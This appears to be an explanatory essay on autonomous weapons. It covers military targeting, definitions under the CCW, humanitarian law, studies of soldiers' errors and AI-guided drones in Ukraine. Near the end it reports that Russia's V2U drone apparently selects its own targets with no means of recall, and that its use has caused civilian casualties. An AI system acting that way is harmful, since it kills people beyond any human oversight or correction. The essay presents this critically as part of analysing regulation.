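# Human, Machine or Combined Decisions in War, and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

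## What does it mean for a person or a machine to decide in war?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Simple versions have been in service since the early 1980s, mostly aboard warships, where they shoot down incoming missiles. With artificial intelligence (AI) and better sensors, engineers can now build weapons that search for more kinds of target in a wider range of places. Armed forces also use software that finds and ranks targets for people to attack. Governments have argued for more than a decade about special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would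 be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A machine can "decide" in the sense that matters here without thinking or understanding anything. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) starts from the everyday meaning of selection, which is using some criteria to choose one of several candidates over the others. A person or a computer program can do this, and a single strike involves many such choices.

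### One strike from aim to assessment

Suppose rockets are falling on a town and a commander wants to stop them. NATO staffs turn such an aim into an attack through the joint targeting cycle, which Sari describes stage by stage. First, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, decides which kinds of target the staff may consider. Some sensitive targets need separate approval from a national or strategic authority. The commander then issues guidance, which in this case would direct the staff towards rocket launchers and their ammunition stores.

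Analysts look for these things in satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. For each candidate they record what it is, where it is, what it does and how much the enemy depends on it. Colleagues check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. Each candidate then goes through validation, a formal review of whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Some candidates go on a no-strike list. Staff officers rank the others against the commander's priorities, match a weapon to each and weigh the civilian harm they expect. A launcher that passes all this goes on an approved list, and a unit is assigned to destroy it. Before firing, the unit must still confirm that the truck in its sights is the launcher on the list, which is called positive identification. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and the commander decides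 whether to attack again.

Because launchers move, one may appear that nobody had planned for. Staffs then use a faster sequence: they find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a response, engage, and then exploit and assess the results. They apply the same criteria in less time and often with less detail about the target.

Sari argues that people could in principle hand any of these activities to a machine, and they have already handed over parts of many. Project Maven, an American programme, uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite pictures. Press reports describe an Israeli system, Habsora, that compares telephone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a suspect phone is at a particular address before alerting an analyst. Militaries reportedly also use AI to rank targets. Judging whether a source is credible has proved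 harder to automate, because it depends on qualitative impressions that are hard to reduce to a formula. No existing system runs the whole process, so the question of whether a person or a machine decided on a strike is usually several questions, one for each step.

### Four ways to divide the work

The drones most familiar from news coverage are remotely piloted. The crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but distance does not change who decides. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such an aircraft may have full control over targeting and the use of force. The crew watches the launcher on a screen, concludes that it is the right one and fires.

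With a decision-support system, such as Maven or Habsora, software proposes, ranks or analyses targets, but at least one person always makes a formal decision before any strike. How much that person actually decides varies greatly. An analyst may treat the output as one clue among several and investigate further, or may have little left to do but confirm it.

A ship's automatic missile defence leaves far less to people during the fight. The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980 and was later adopted by more than twenty other states. Once its crew has switched it on, Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement. An incoming missile leaves too little time for people to carry out these steps. The task is also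 easier than most because few civilians are likely to be near a missile heading for a warship.

Loitering munitions are weapons that circle over an area before they attack. Sari's essay *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes one called Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. Harpy circles, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack. People have already decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the particular radar it destroys.

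| Case | What people settle beforehand | Who or what picks the individual target | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The mission and the rules for opening fire | The crew | In the loop |
| Decision-support system with human approval | The data and the criteria for a proposal | A person, from the software's proposals | In the loop |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | When to switch it on and what counts as a threat | The weapon | On the loop, or out of it when time is too short |
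| Loitering munition searching for a class of targets | The search area and the target profile | The weapon | Out of the loop |

### What the loop labels leave out

The labels in the last column are common shorthand. A person is in the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, and on the loop if they supervise the weapon and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody is involved after activation.

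The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurred. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. It classes the gun as out of the loop even though its commander can switch it off, and treats the difference as one of degree. Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence may also allow for human control, but people cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as those systems act. An off switch is of little use if the operator has only two seconds to understand what is happening.

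A larger difficulty is that labels such as "in the loop" describe when somebody could intervene, but not whether anyone knew what the weapon was going to hit. An officer who orders the launch of a Harpy has approved an attack and might claim to be in the loop, but has chosen only a class of targets, enemy radars in a certain area, and has seen none of them. If a crew instead identifies one particular radar, checks it and fires a missile that nobody can recall, a person has chosen the target even though no one is in the loop after launch.

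Sari calls the missing step individuation, which means confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. Someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. For a weapon that looks for a class of targets, nobody can complete that step in advance. The legal meaning of "attack" adds to the confusion. The law defines an attack as "acts of violence", in the plural, so one attack can include many separate engagements, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security discusses in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), published in full on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. On that reading, a person can approve an attack without approving each target in it.

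How risky this is depends partly on the target profile. A hostile radar can be identified by its signal. Another Israeli weapon, Rafael's SPICE-250, has a mode that matches camera images against learned representations of target types, so it relies on visible features as proxies for the legally relevant facts. A vehicle's shape is evidence of its purpose, but it can be misleading.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

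Official definitions also distinguish between picking a target and picking a class of targets. The United States Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The department instead classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

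The closest thing to an internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that works on these weapons. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and attack targets "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

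Before the Group adopted this text, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The Group considered proposals based on these criteria but did not adopt them. It seems to follow that the characterisation covers a drone with an autonomous attack mode even if its crews normally fly it by hand, and a weapon built to destroy equipment if it can also kill people.

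The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the text means a group that people have determined themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. Setting a category in advance and leaving the system to work out which objects within it to attack does not take a weapon outside the characterisation. By this test, Harpy is an autonomous weapon, although people decided that it should hunt radars, but a missile aimed at one radar that its crew has already picked out is not.

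Lundgren and Wood find the experts' wording far too broad. Debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so even a system that engages only objects is "capable of" causing death. They make a similar complaint about the American definition, which covers landmines. They propose keeping a broad base definition and adding details, such as the type of target, for each purpose. That seems sensible, because a lawmaker deciding what to prohibit needs to know much more about a weapon than that it is autonomous. The broad definition at least keeps a maker from escaping scrutiny by describing its product differently.

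Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition is stricter. It requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, and that someone deploys to exert physical force. The agent may also be able to change the rules by which it operates. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites itself, so this definition makes autonomous weapons unlawful from the outset and leaves nothing to debate. But the definition makes rule-changing optional, which weakens the objection. Strict definitions do have a practical drawback, however. Britain once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The sections that follow use the broad sense, in which Phalanx and Harpy both count as autonomous.

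### The rules that a decision has to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the use of any weapon. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about targeting.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. They may not attack fighters who have surrendered or been put out of action by wounds (*hors de combat*). Applying the rule can require up-to-date information about a target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. An attack may be lawful while the soldiers are aboard and unlawful after they leave, though the bus looks the same. Tanks, warships and military radars are military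 by nature and pose this problem far less often.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the rocket launcher stands beside a full apartment block. If it has run out of rockets and its crew has abandoned it, destroying it gains almost nothing, so an attack likely to kill dozens of residents would be disproportionate. If it is about to fire on advancing troops, the advantage is greater and the judgement is harder. No formula converts civilian deaths into military advantage, so the person deciding has to compare two very different things under uncertainty.

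The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A drone crew following the launcher might see children gather around it and wait to strike until the launcher has left the town. The rule requires more of a crew with an hour to watch than of one under fire, because the first can feasibly do more.

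These judgements all depend on facts about a particular target and place shortly before a weapon strikes. A pilot watching a screen may have those facts, but someone launching a Harpy does not yet know which radar it will find or who will be near it. Lawyers dispute whether people may leave any of the assessment to the weapon. Past practice has kept the problem small. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there were no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that forces are loosening these limits.

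### Three levels of decision

People make decisions in war at three levels. At the highest, political leaders decide whether to go to war, and whether to widen or end one. Their decisions to resort to force fall under a different body of law from decisions about how to fight, and a mistake can lead to more deaths than any single strike. At the middle level, commanders and their staffs plan operations, deciding what to achieve and where, which forces to use, which kinds of target to attack, and how much risk to civilians to accept. At the lowest level, people decide whether to attack a particular target. Leaders may have days or months to decide, while the crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds.

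An autonomous weapon acts at the lowest of these levels, while software that only informs people can influence decisions at all of them. It can even inform a cabinet's judgment of whether an enemy is about to strike, a use that no definition of an autonomous weapon covers. Autonomy can also move human decisions from one level to another. A crew that launches a loitering munition still makes a decision, but earlier and in more general terms, much as a planner does when choosing a set of targets. Much of the dispute over such weapons is about whether such a general decision can substitute for a decision about the particular person or object the weapon hits.

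The question behind that dispute, posed in Scharre's essay, is which decisions would still require human judgement if every technology were available, "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't". Scharre proposed starting from the human side because any rule built around the technology of 2018 would soon be out of date, and opponents of a ban could point to technical progress and argue that machines might one day outperform people in war.

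There are two reasons for keeping a person in charge of decisions in war, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that machines make mistakes people would avoid. This reason weakens as machines improve, and it can be tested with evidence about accuracy. The second is that some decisions, perhaps above all the decision to kill, belong to a being who can understand what is at stake and answer for it. This reason would still apply if a weapon were perfectly accurate. Scharre used the law to explain part of what it means for a person to decide. The law places its duties on people and treats only people as combatants, so a person must judge whether an attack is lawful and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to do so. Scharre left open how much knowledge is enough, and how far or how long a weapon may range before the judgement made at launch no longer applies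 to what it finds.

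## How well do people decide in combat?

The claim that machines make mistakes people would avoid depends on how often people make mistakes themselves. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics of these weapons have mostly ignored human error. He says they imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably acts on his conclusions. Heller thinks no such soldier exists, and cites decades of psychological research in support.

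Heller's main example is a scene that Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had used to argue against them. Two boys point realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. To hold fire, the soldier must recognize that the mother is afraid, not angry, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his own weapon in time. Heller accepts that in perfect circumstances a person might manage this and a machine might fail, but he then changes the circumstances. The boys are now fifteen, and they meet the soldier in the middle of a noisy battle, where a mistake at any of the four steps could kill them. The soldier is a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed.

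### What the experiments measured

Heller sorts the causes of such mistakes into cognitive biases, physiological limits, situational constraints, negative emotions and social biases. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

Cognitive biases are systematic errors that arise when people judge quickly by rules of thumb. In a 1993 study that Heller cites, Bruce Perrin and two colleagues tested naval officers trained to defend a ship against aircraft. In six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each, the officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft using radar emissions, airline schedules, radio messages and changes in height and speed. They neglected base rates (how common each kind of aircraft was) and paid little attention to how reliable each source was. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their judgement. They also gave more weight to information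 that fitted their final conclusion, and remembered more of it. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This result probably applies to combat better than most, because the officers were doing a realistic version of their own job. However, the study examined how they weighed evidence and did not estimate how often they would shoot down the wrong aircraft.

Heller's most striking figure on physiological limits comes from a 2001 study of sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets, in which 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Exhaustion is common in war, but the cadets' condition was extreme. Deployed soldiers in other studies that Heller cites slept 5.5 to 6.5 hours a night. The cadets may also have been readier to obey because they trusted that nobody would order a real killing in an experiment. Heller gives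 no matching figure for rested cadets, so it is hard to know how much sleep deprivation contributed to the result.

The evidence on situational constraints is thinner. Heller reports that soldiers disposing of explosives in loud noise work faster but make more errors, that heat impairs map reading and the sense of time, and that time pressure makes people quicker but less accurate. He does not say how large these effects are. He does give a figure for mental fatigue, which he counts as a physiological limit but which these conditions make worse. Soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task became 16% more likely to shoot at a target in error. Real operations last far longer than 49 minutes, so the effect in combat could be larger. But the 16% is a relative increase, so the number of extra mistakes is unclear without the starting rate.

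Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were trying to surrender. The anxious officers decided wrongly close to 20% of the time, almost twice as often as calmer officers. Combat is more frightening than any laboratory, which suggests that soldiers could do worse. But the officers could only shoot or not shoot, while a patrol can sometimes take cover, shout a warning or wait. Stress also impairs experienced soldiers. After Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, harsh weather and hard exercise, their attention, memory and reasoning had declined by more than alcohol intoxication would cause.

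Heller uses "social bias" to mean groupthink, the tendency of a close group to seek agreement rather than consider alternatives. He relies on a description of the groups most prone to it, which are cohesive, under threat, short of time and led by a forceful superior. That sounds like many military units, but he cites no experiment in which soldiers made worse targeting decisions as a group than alone. There is better evidence for the effect of ethnic stereotypes, which he treats as a cognitive bias. Kevin Fleming and colleagues (2010) showed American military cadets a face, then a brief glimpse of a man holding a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. The cadets wrongly chose to shoot more often when the face was that of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress.

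Taken together, the experiments are good evidence that stress, fatigue and expectation make people more likely to shoot when they should not. Their error rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in war, because those rates depend on how many unarmed people the researchers choose to show, how ambiguous they make them and how long each one appears.

### How troops in Iraq said they treated civilians

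Soldiers also harm civilians whom they have identified correctly. The US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team survey (MHAT IV) asked troops in Iraq about this in August and September 2006. It sampled 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Los Angeles Times, *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*). *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture acceptable to save a comrade's life. One in ten said they had mistreated a noncombatant, which the survey team defined as stealing, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone needlessly.

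Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that good leadership had stopped the troops from acting on it. That was true of most respondents, but not of the tenth who admitted mistreatment. Pollock also said that soldiers with high anger, heavy combat exposure or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. HuffPost reported that officials had chosen the units with the most combat exposure, so mistreatment may be less common in the force as a whole than the percentages suggest. Within those units, the survey may have undercounted it because respondents had to report their own offences.

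Heller doubts that better training could help. Army researchers considered teaching soldiers to think of the opposite of what they were about to decide, but concluded that soldiers in contact with an enemy often lack the time. Merely telling people about biases has not worked consistently. Holding people accountable for their decisions reduces bias somewhat but does not eliminate it.

Conduct may be easier to change. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme given to an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Unit leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing film scenes with their own soldiers, including a village search after a battle and a child who might be a combatant. It compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with those of 421 surveyed about three months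 after it. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting or kicking noncombatants also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have just heard their commander condemn misconduct may be less willing to admit it. Still, the later group had seen more combat, the study's strongest predictor of mistreatment, so one would have expected its answers to be worse. The results are some evidence that soldiers can be improved, but they do not show that an hour of discussion would help a gunner tell a farmer from a fighter.

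### Mistaken identity

Mistakes of that kind account for a large share of the civilians whom soldiers kill. Larry Lewis's *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study of what battlefield experience implies for autonomous weapons, estimated that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Gregory McNeal attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to it. Heller cites both figures. They matter for the debate over machines because these soldiers did not mean to kill civilians, so better identification might have prevented deaths that greater compassion would not have.

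In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller cite friendly fire as further evidence. In the 1991 Gulf War, it accounted for 24% of American casualties and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed. Soldiers have strong reasons to avoid shooting at their own side, so indifference to the victims cannot explain these errors. However, these figures are shares of American losses, not error rates. Friendly fire will make up a large share of losses whenever the enemy inflicts few, even if soldiers identify almost every vehicle correctly.

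Two American attacks in Afghanistan illustrate how forces can persist in a misidentification despite evidence against it. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing dozens of civilians. According to the legal scholar Peter Margulies, whose account Heller relies on, the military began by assuming that the building was a Taliban base. There were extensive indications that it was not, but the building had a distinctive type of arch, as did a Taliban base nearby, and the military took the match as confirmation.

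The arch did not confirm that the Taliban were in the building, because arches are common in the region. A feature is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely to appear when the theory is true than when it is false. If eight in ten large buildings in a town have such arches, whoever occupies them, seeing one should not change the estimated chance that the Taliban are inside. Margulies calls the error confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Heller adds that the military also neglected the base rate, since it did not know how many other buildings had the same arch.

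The second attack was a drone strike on a car in Kabul in August 2021, during the last days of the American withdrawal. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected the Islamic State group to launch a suicide attack from a particular location, using a car of a particular make and model. When a matching car appeared there, personnel assumed it was the one. They discounted two facts that did not fit: a California-based nutrition charity was present at the location, and the drone's operators saw people moving unexpectedly in the compound. The Air Force general who investigated the strike named confirmation bias as a cause.

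A hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, which Heller also describes, shows why a vehicle that matches a description can be weak evidence of who is inside. A commander hunting three enemy officials learns that men in tan uniforms are driving a white jeep with a black roof towards the border. A decision-support system indicates that the officials probably use such a vehicle, so the commander sends a drone to destroy it. The passengers turn out to be civilians. The commander had not asked how common such vehicles were, and most cars in the area matched the description.

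In both Kunduz and Kabul, information that should have raised doubt was available before the attack. The Kabul operators were watching by drone, without the personal danger that an infantry soldier faces. People can therefore make fatal mistakes without fear or exhaustion, and removing them from danger will not always prevent such mistakes. Replacing the operators with a machine might not have helped either, since a machine told to look for that make of car in that place might have picked out the same car. Both cases are known because they went wrong, so they show a good deal about how people fail but not how often a crew in a similar position looked again and held fire.

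### What people can notice, refuse and forgo

People can also use ordinary knowledge of life to interpret a situation, an ability that a list of biases leaves out. Trabucco and Heller describe women cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces had previously attacked. A tired soldier might mistake the sickles for weapons and the cutting for trench-digging, but someone familiar with harvests could recognise at once what the women were doing and why. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that millennia of primate evolution have made people very good at working out what others intend.

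Heller replies that people are worse at reading others than they think. Test subjects often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger, and people fall back on stereotypes when judging those who seem unlike themselves. Bomber crews and artillery operators never see the people they kill, and drone video seldom shows faces clearly enough to read. Heller does accept that human understanding could make the difference in some cases, such as that of the boys with toy guns. These will mostly be close encounters on patrols, at checkpoints and in house searches, where a soldier can watch how people behave.

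A person may also notice that something does not fit and act on the doubt. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. But noticing is not enough. The operators in Kabul saw the unexpected movement, and before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, members of its crew considered more than once that the approaching aircraft might be civilian.

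Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order or stop someone else's crime. Duncan Purves and colleagues argue that a machine without moral judgement could not resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Surveys offer some evidence that soldiers do intervene. Before the ethics training that Warner and colleagues assessed, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had witnessed a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped a member from doing so. We can't tell whether the two answers refer to the same incidents, but if they are roughly honest, intervention was not rare compared with the abuse that soldiers saw.

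### Does war need compassion?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think compassion is the most important thing a machine lacks. Some make this a legal argument, such as Peter Asaro, who holds that IHL explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion. More often the argument is ethical, as when Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Alex Leveringhaus extends the argument to enemy soldiers and thinks that anyone about to kill one must remain free not to.

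The political theorist Michael Walzer tells a story that supports this view. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day and had not realised he was in their line of fire. They could lawfully have shot him. After some debate they frightened him away instead.

Heller first replies that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the law. The rule of distinction protects civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*, whatever the attacker feels. Any other enemy combatant is a lawful target at any time, so sparing one is an ethical choice that no rule requires. This reply answers Asaro but not Leveringhaus, who agrees that soldiers have no duty to show mercy and values it because it goes beyond what the law requires.

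He argues next that soldiers' stress and anger do far more harm than their compassion does good. Compassion cannot prevent mistaken killings, and it has little chance to operate when a crew drops bombs from 25,000 feet. Heller weighs the occasional civilian saved by a merciful soldier against the civilians whom soldiers kill on purpose. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or forces were each intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to obey criminal orders than to refuse them. The inference is shaky because massacres leave bodies to count, while an order that soldiers refused may leave no record. Many massacres also result from policy rather than from soldiers losing their tempers. A government that wanted a massacre could program its weapons to carry one out, a possibility that Christof Heyns, a former United Nations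 expert on unlawful killings, acknowledged even while listing the emotions that machines lack.

Heller's last point is that mercy can have bad results. The soldiers' sergeant at Anzio said they should have killed the German they had spared, because the Germans would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man might have gone on to kill prisoners or Jews, and that the aggressor would win if enough defending soldiers held their fire. But the man may just as well have done no further harm. Mercy also seems unlikely to become common enough to lose a war, since by figures Heller himself cites, about 90% of soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy during combat. The example does show that sparing an enemy can shift danger onto other people, but it doesn't settle the moral claim that only a person may decide to kill.

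### The missing baseline

Despite all this evidence, nobody knows how often soldiers attack the wrong target. Bo (2025) raises this as a central objection to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Militaries keep much of the relevant information secret and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so she asks whether a meaningful comparison with machines is possible.

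Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object to scoring people and machines against each other. They argue that this treats war as an engineering problem and leaves out a soldier's understanding of what it means to kill. Heller accuses critics of comparing real machines with an ideal soldier. Schwarz and Renic reply that he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine, relying partly on accuracy figures from companies that sell recognition software.

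Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls Bo's concern legitimate, since psychologists cannot reproduce the danger of combat. He thinks the experiments still indicate how likely soldiers are to err, and adds that there are extensive statistics on how accurately they shoot. In one Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter failed to hit 23 of 40 targets, the minimum for qualification. Poor shooting endangers bystanders, but the dispute is mostly about whether soldiers choose the right targets, which accuracy statistics don't measure.

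Bo is right about the general comparison. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times soldiers faced a choice, including every time they correctly left a civilian alone, and armies have little reason to record those. There is also no single human rate, because a frightened recruit in a street fight and a targeting team with three days to study a building will make different mistakes at different frequencies.

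Narrower comparisons look more feasible. Trabucco and Heller, who concede that no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines exists, propose listing the tasks that a legal rule requires and testing how well each performs them. In their simpler example, an attacker sees a parked truck loaded with building supplies. The attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. Researchers could show soldiers and software the same recorded images and count the errors at each step. Such a test would not reproduce the fear of combat, and it would work poorly for proportionality, where there is often no agreed right answer. It could still replace some of the guesswork about distinction.

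The gap in the evidence is a bigger problem for Heller's argument than he acknowledges. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and he requires the state that wants to use it to show this. That requirement is easy to meet where people can hardly do the job at all, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. But a state that has never measured its soldiers' mistakes in cities has nothing to compare its weapon with there, so under Heller's test it could not yet use the weapon in a city.

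## How well do machines decide in combat?

Machines are easier to test than soldiers because engineers can show the same software a million images, vary the weather and count the mistakes. But most published figures on AI weapons measure how often a drone reaches its target. Comparing machines with soldiers requires knowing how often the target was lawful, and very few figures measure that.

### From image to attack

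When a drone's camera points at a road, software on board searches the picture for possible objects of interest, works out what each one most likely is, and follows it from frame to frame. Engineers call these steps detection, classification and tracking, and the whole process automatic target recognition.

Classification usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from thousands of labelled images. For each patch of an image, it calculates a score for every category it knows, for example 0.90 for a tank, 0.08 for a truck and 0.02 for anything else. Engineers treat the top score as the system's confidence and set a threshold for acting on it. If the threshold is 0.85, the software labels this patch a tank and either draws a box around it for a pilot or, in an autonomous weapon, steers the weapon towards it. With a threshold of 0.95, it would do neither. A higher threshold means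 fewer trucks are mistaken for tanks but more tanks are missed, so whoever sets it decides in advance how much risk to civilians to accept.

The score reflects how closely an image resembles the training examples. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers the drone towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. The bus in the ICRC's example is a lawful target only while soldiers are aboard, but it would get much the same score after they left.

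Many of Ukraine's AI drones leave target classification to the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a module made by a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law. The pilot spots a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. This is called terminal or last-mile guidance. Because a person has picked the individual truck, such a drone would probably fall outside the GGE's characterisation of an autonomous weapon.

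### Hit rates in Ukraine

The same CSIS report gives the best-known hit rates, which are for small first-person-view (FPV) drones that a pilot steers through a live video feed. Based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone makers, it puts their success rate at about 10 to 20% when flown by hand and 70 to 80% with terminal guidance, in which software on the drone steers the final approach. A large gain is plausible because the software needs no radio link. When a pilot is steering, portable jammers can cut that link in the last 200 or 300 metres, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving target hard to hit.

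The size of the gain is less certain. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so for them guidance would roughly double the rate. A success also means only that the drone reached the tank or trench, not necessarily that it hit the weak spot that would destroy it. The figures come from interviews, not from a trial in which crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) notes that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report, once advised the Ukrainian government. The Christian Science Monitor reports that in July 2024 a Ukrainian official predicted hit rates of around 80%, so the figure had circulated as a forecast before CSIS reported a similar one as a finding.

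Sellers' claims need even more caution. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* (Litnarovych) reports that the chief executive of The Fourth Law says its module makes drones two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine describes a test of that module in which all of the first ten launches hit. But even a module that hits 80% of the time would hit all ten in about one test in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and companies have more reason to publicise a perfect test than one with misses.

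Other accounts report worse performance. According to National Security Journal, both armies struggled to use machine-learning drones effectively in 2024 and early 2025. Russia's Lancet-3 performed inconsistently, and developers turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and are immune to radio jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although manufacturers had told CSIS that the VGI-9 guidance system could strike vehicles travelling at 80 km/h.

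Performance seems to have improved since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says the software made it possible to strike what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away. Adoption on this scale is arguably better evidence than any of the percentages, because units under fire have little reason to keep using software that does not work. But it is evidence only of how well the software steers drones to a target. In the strike Reuters describes, the pilot still had to judge whether the vehicle was a tank.

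### Drones that find their own targets

Some drones now also select the vehicle to attack. In March 2025, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described both sides as adding machine learning for narrow tasks on the way to fully AI-driven drones. A year later, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat.

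Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found computers able to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. Observers had also seen V2Us fly through jamming, select targets and use visual markings to coordinate in groups. If the analysis is right, nobody can call off a V2U after launch. Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties, which suggests how much error an army may tolerate. Calculating the drone's error rate would require a count of all its attacks.

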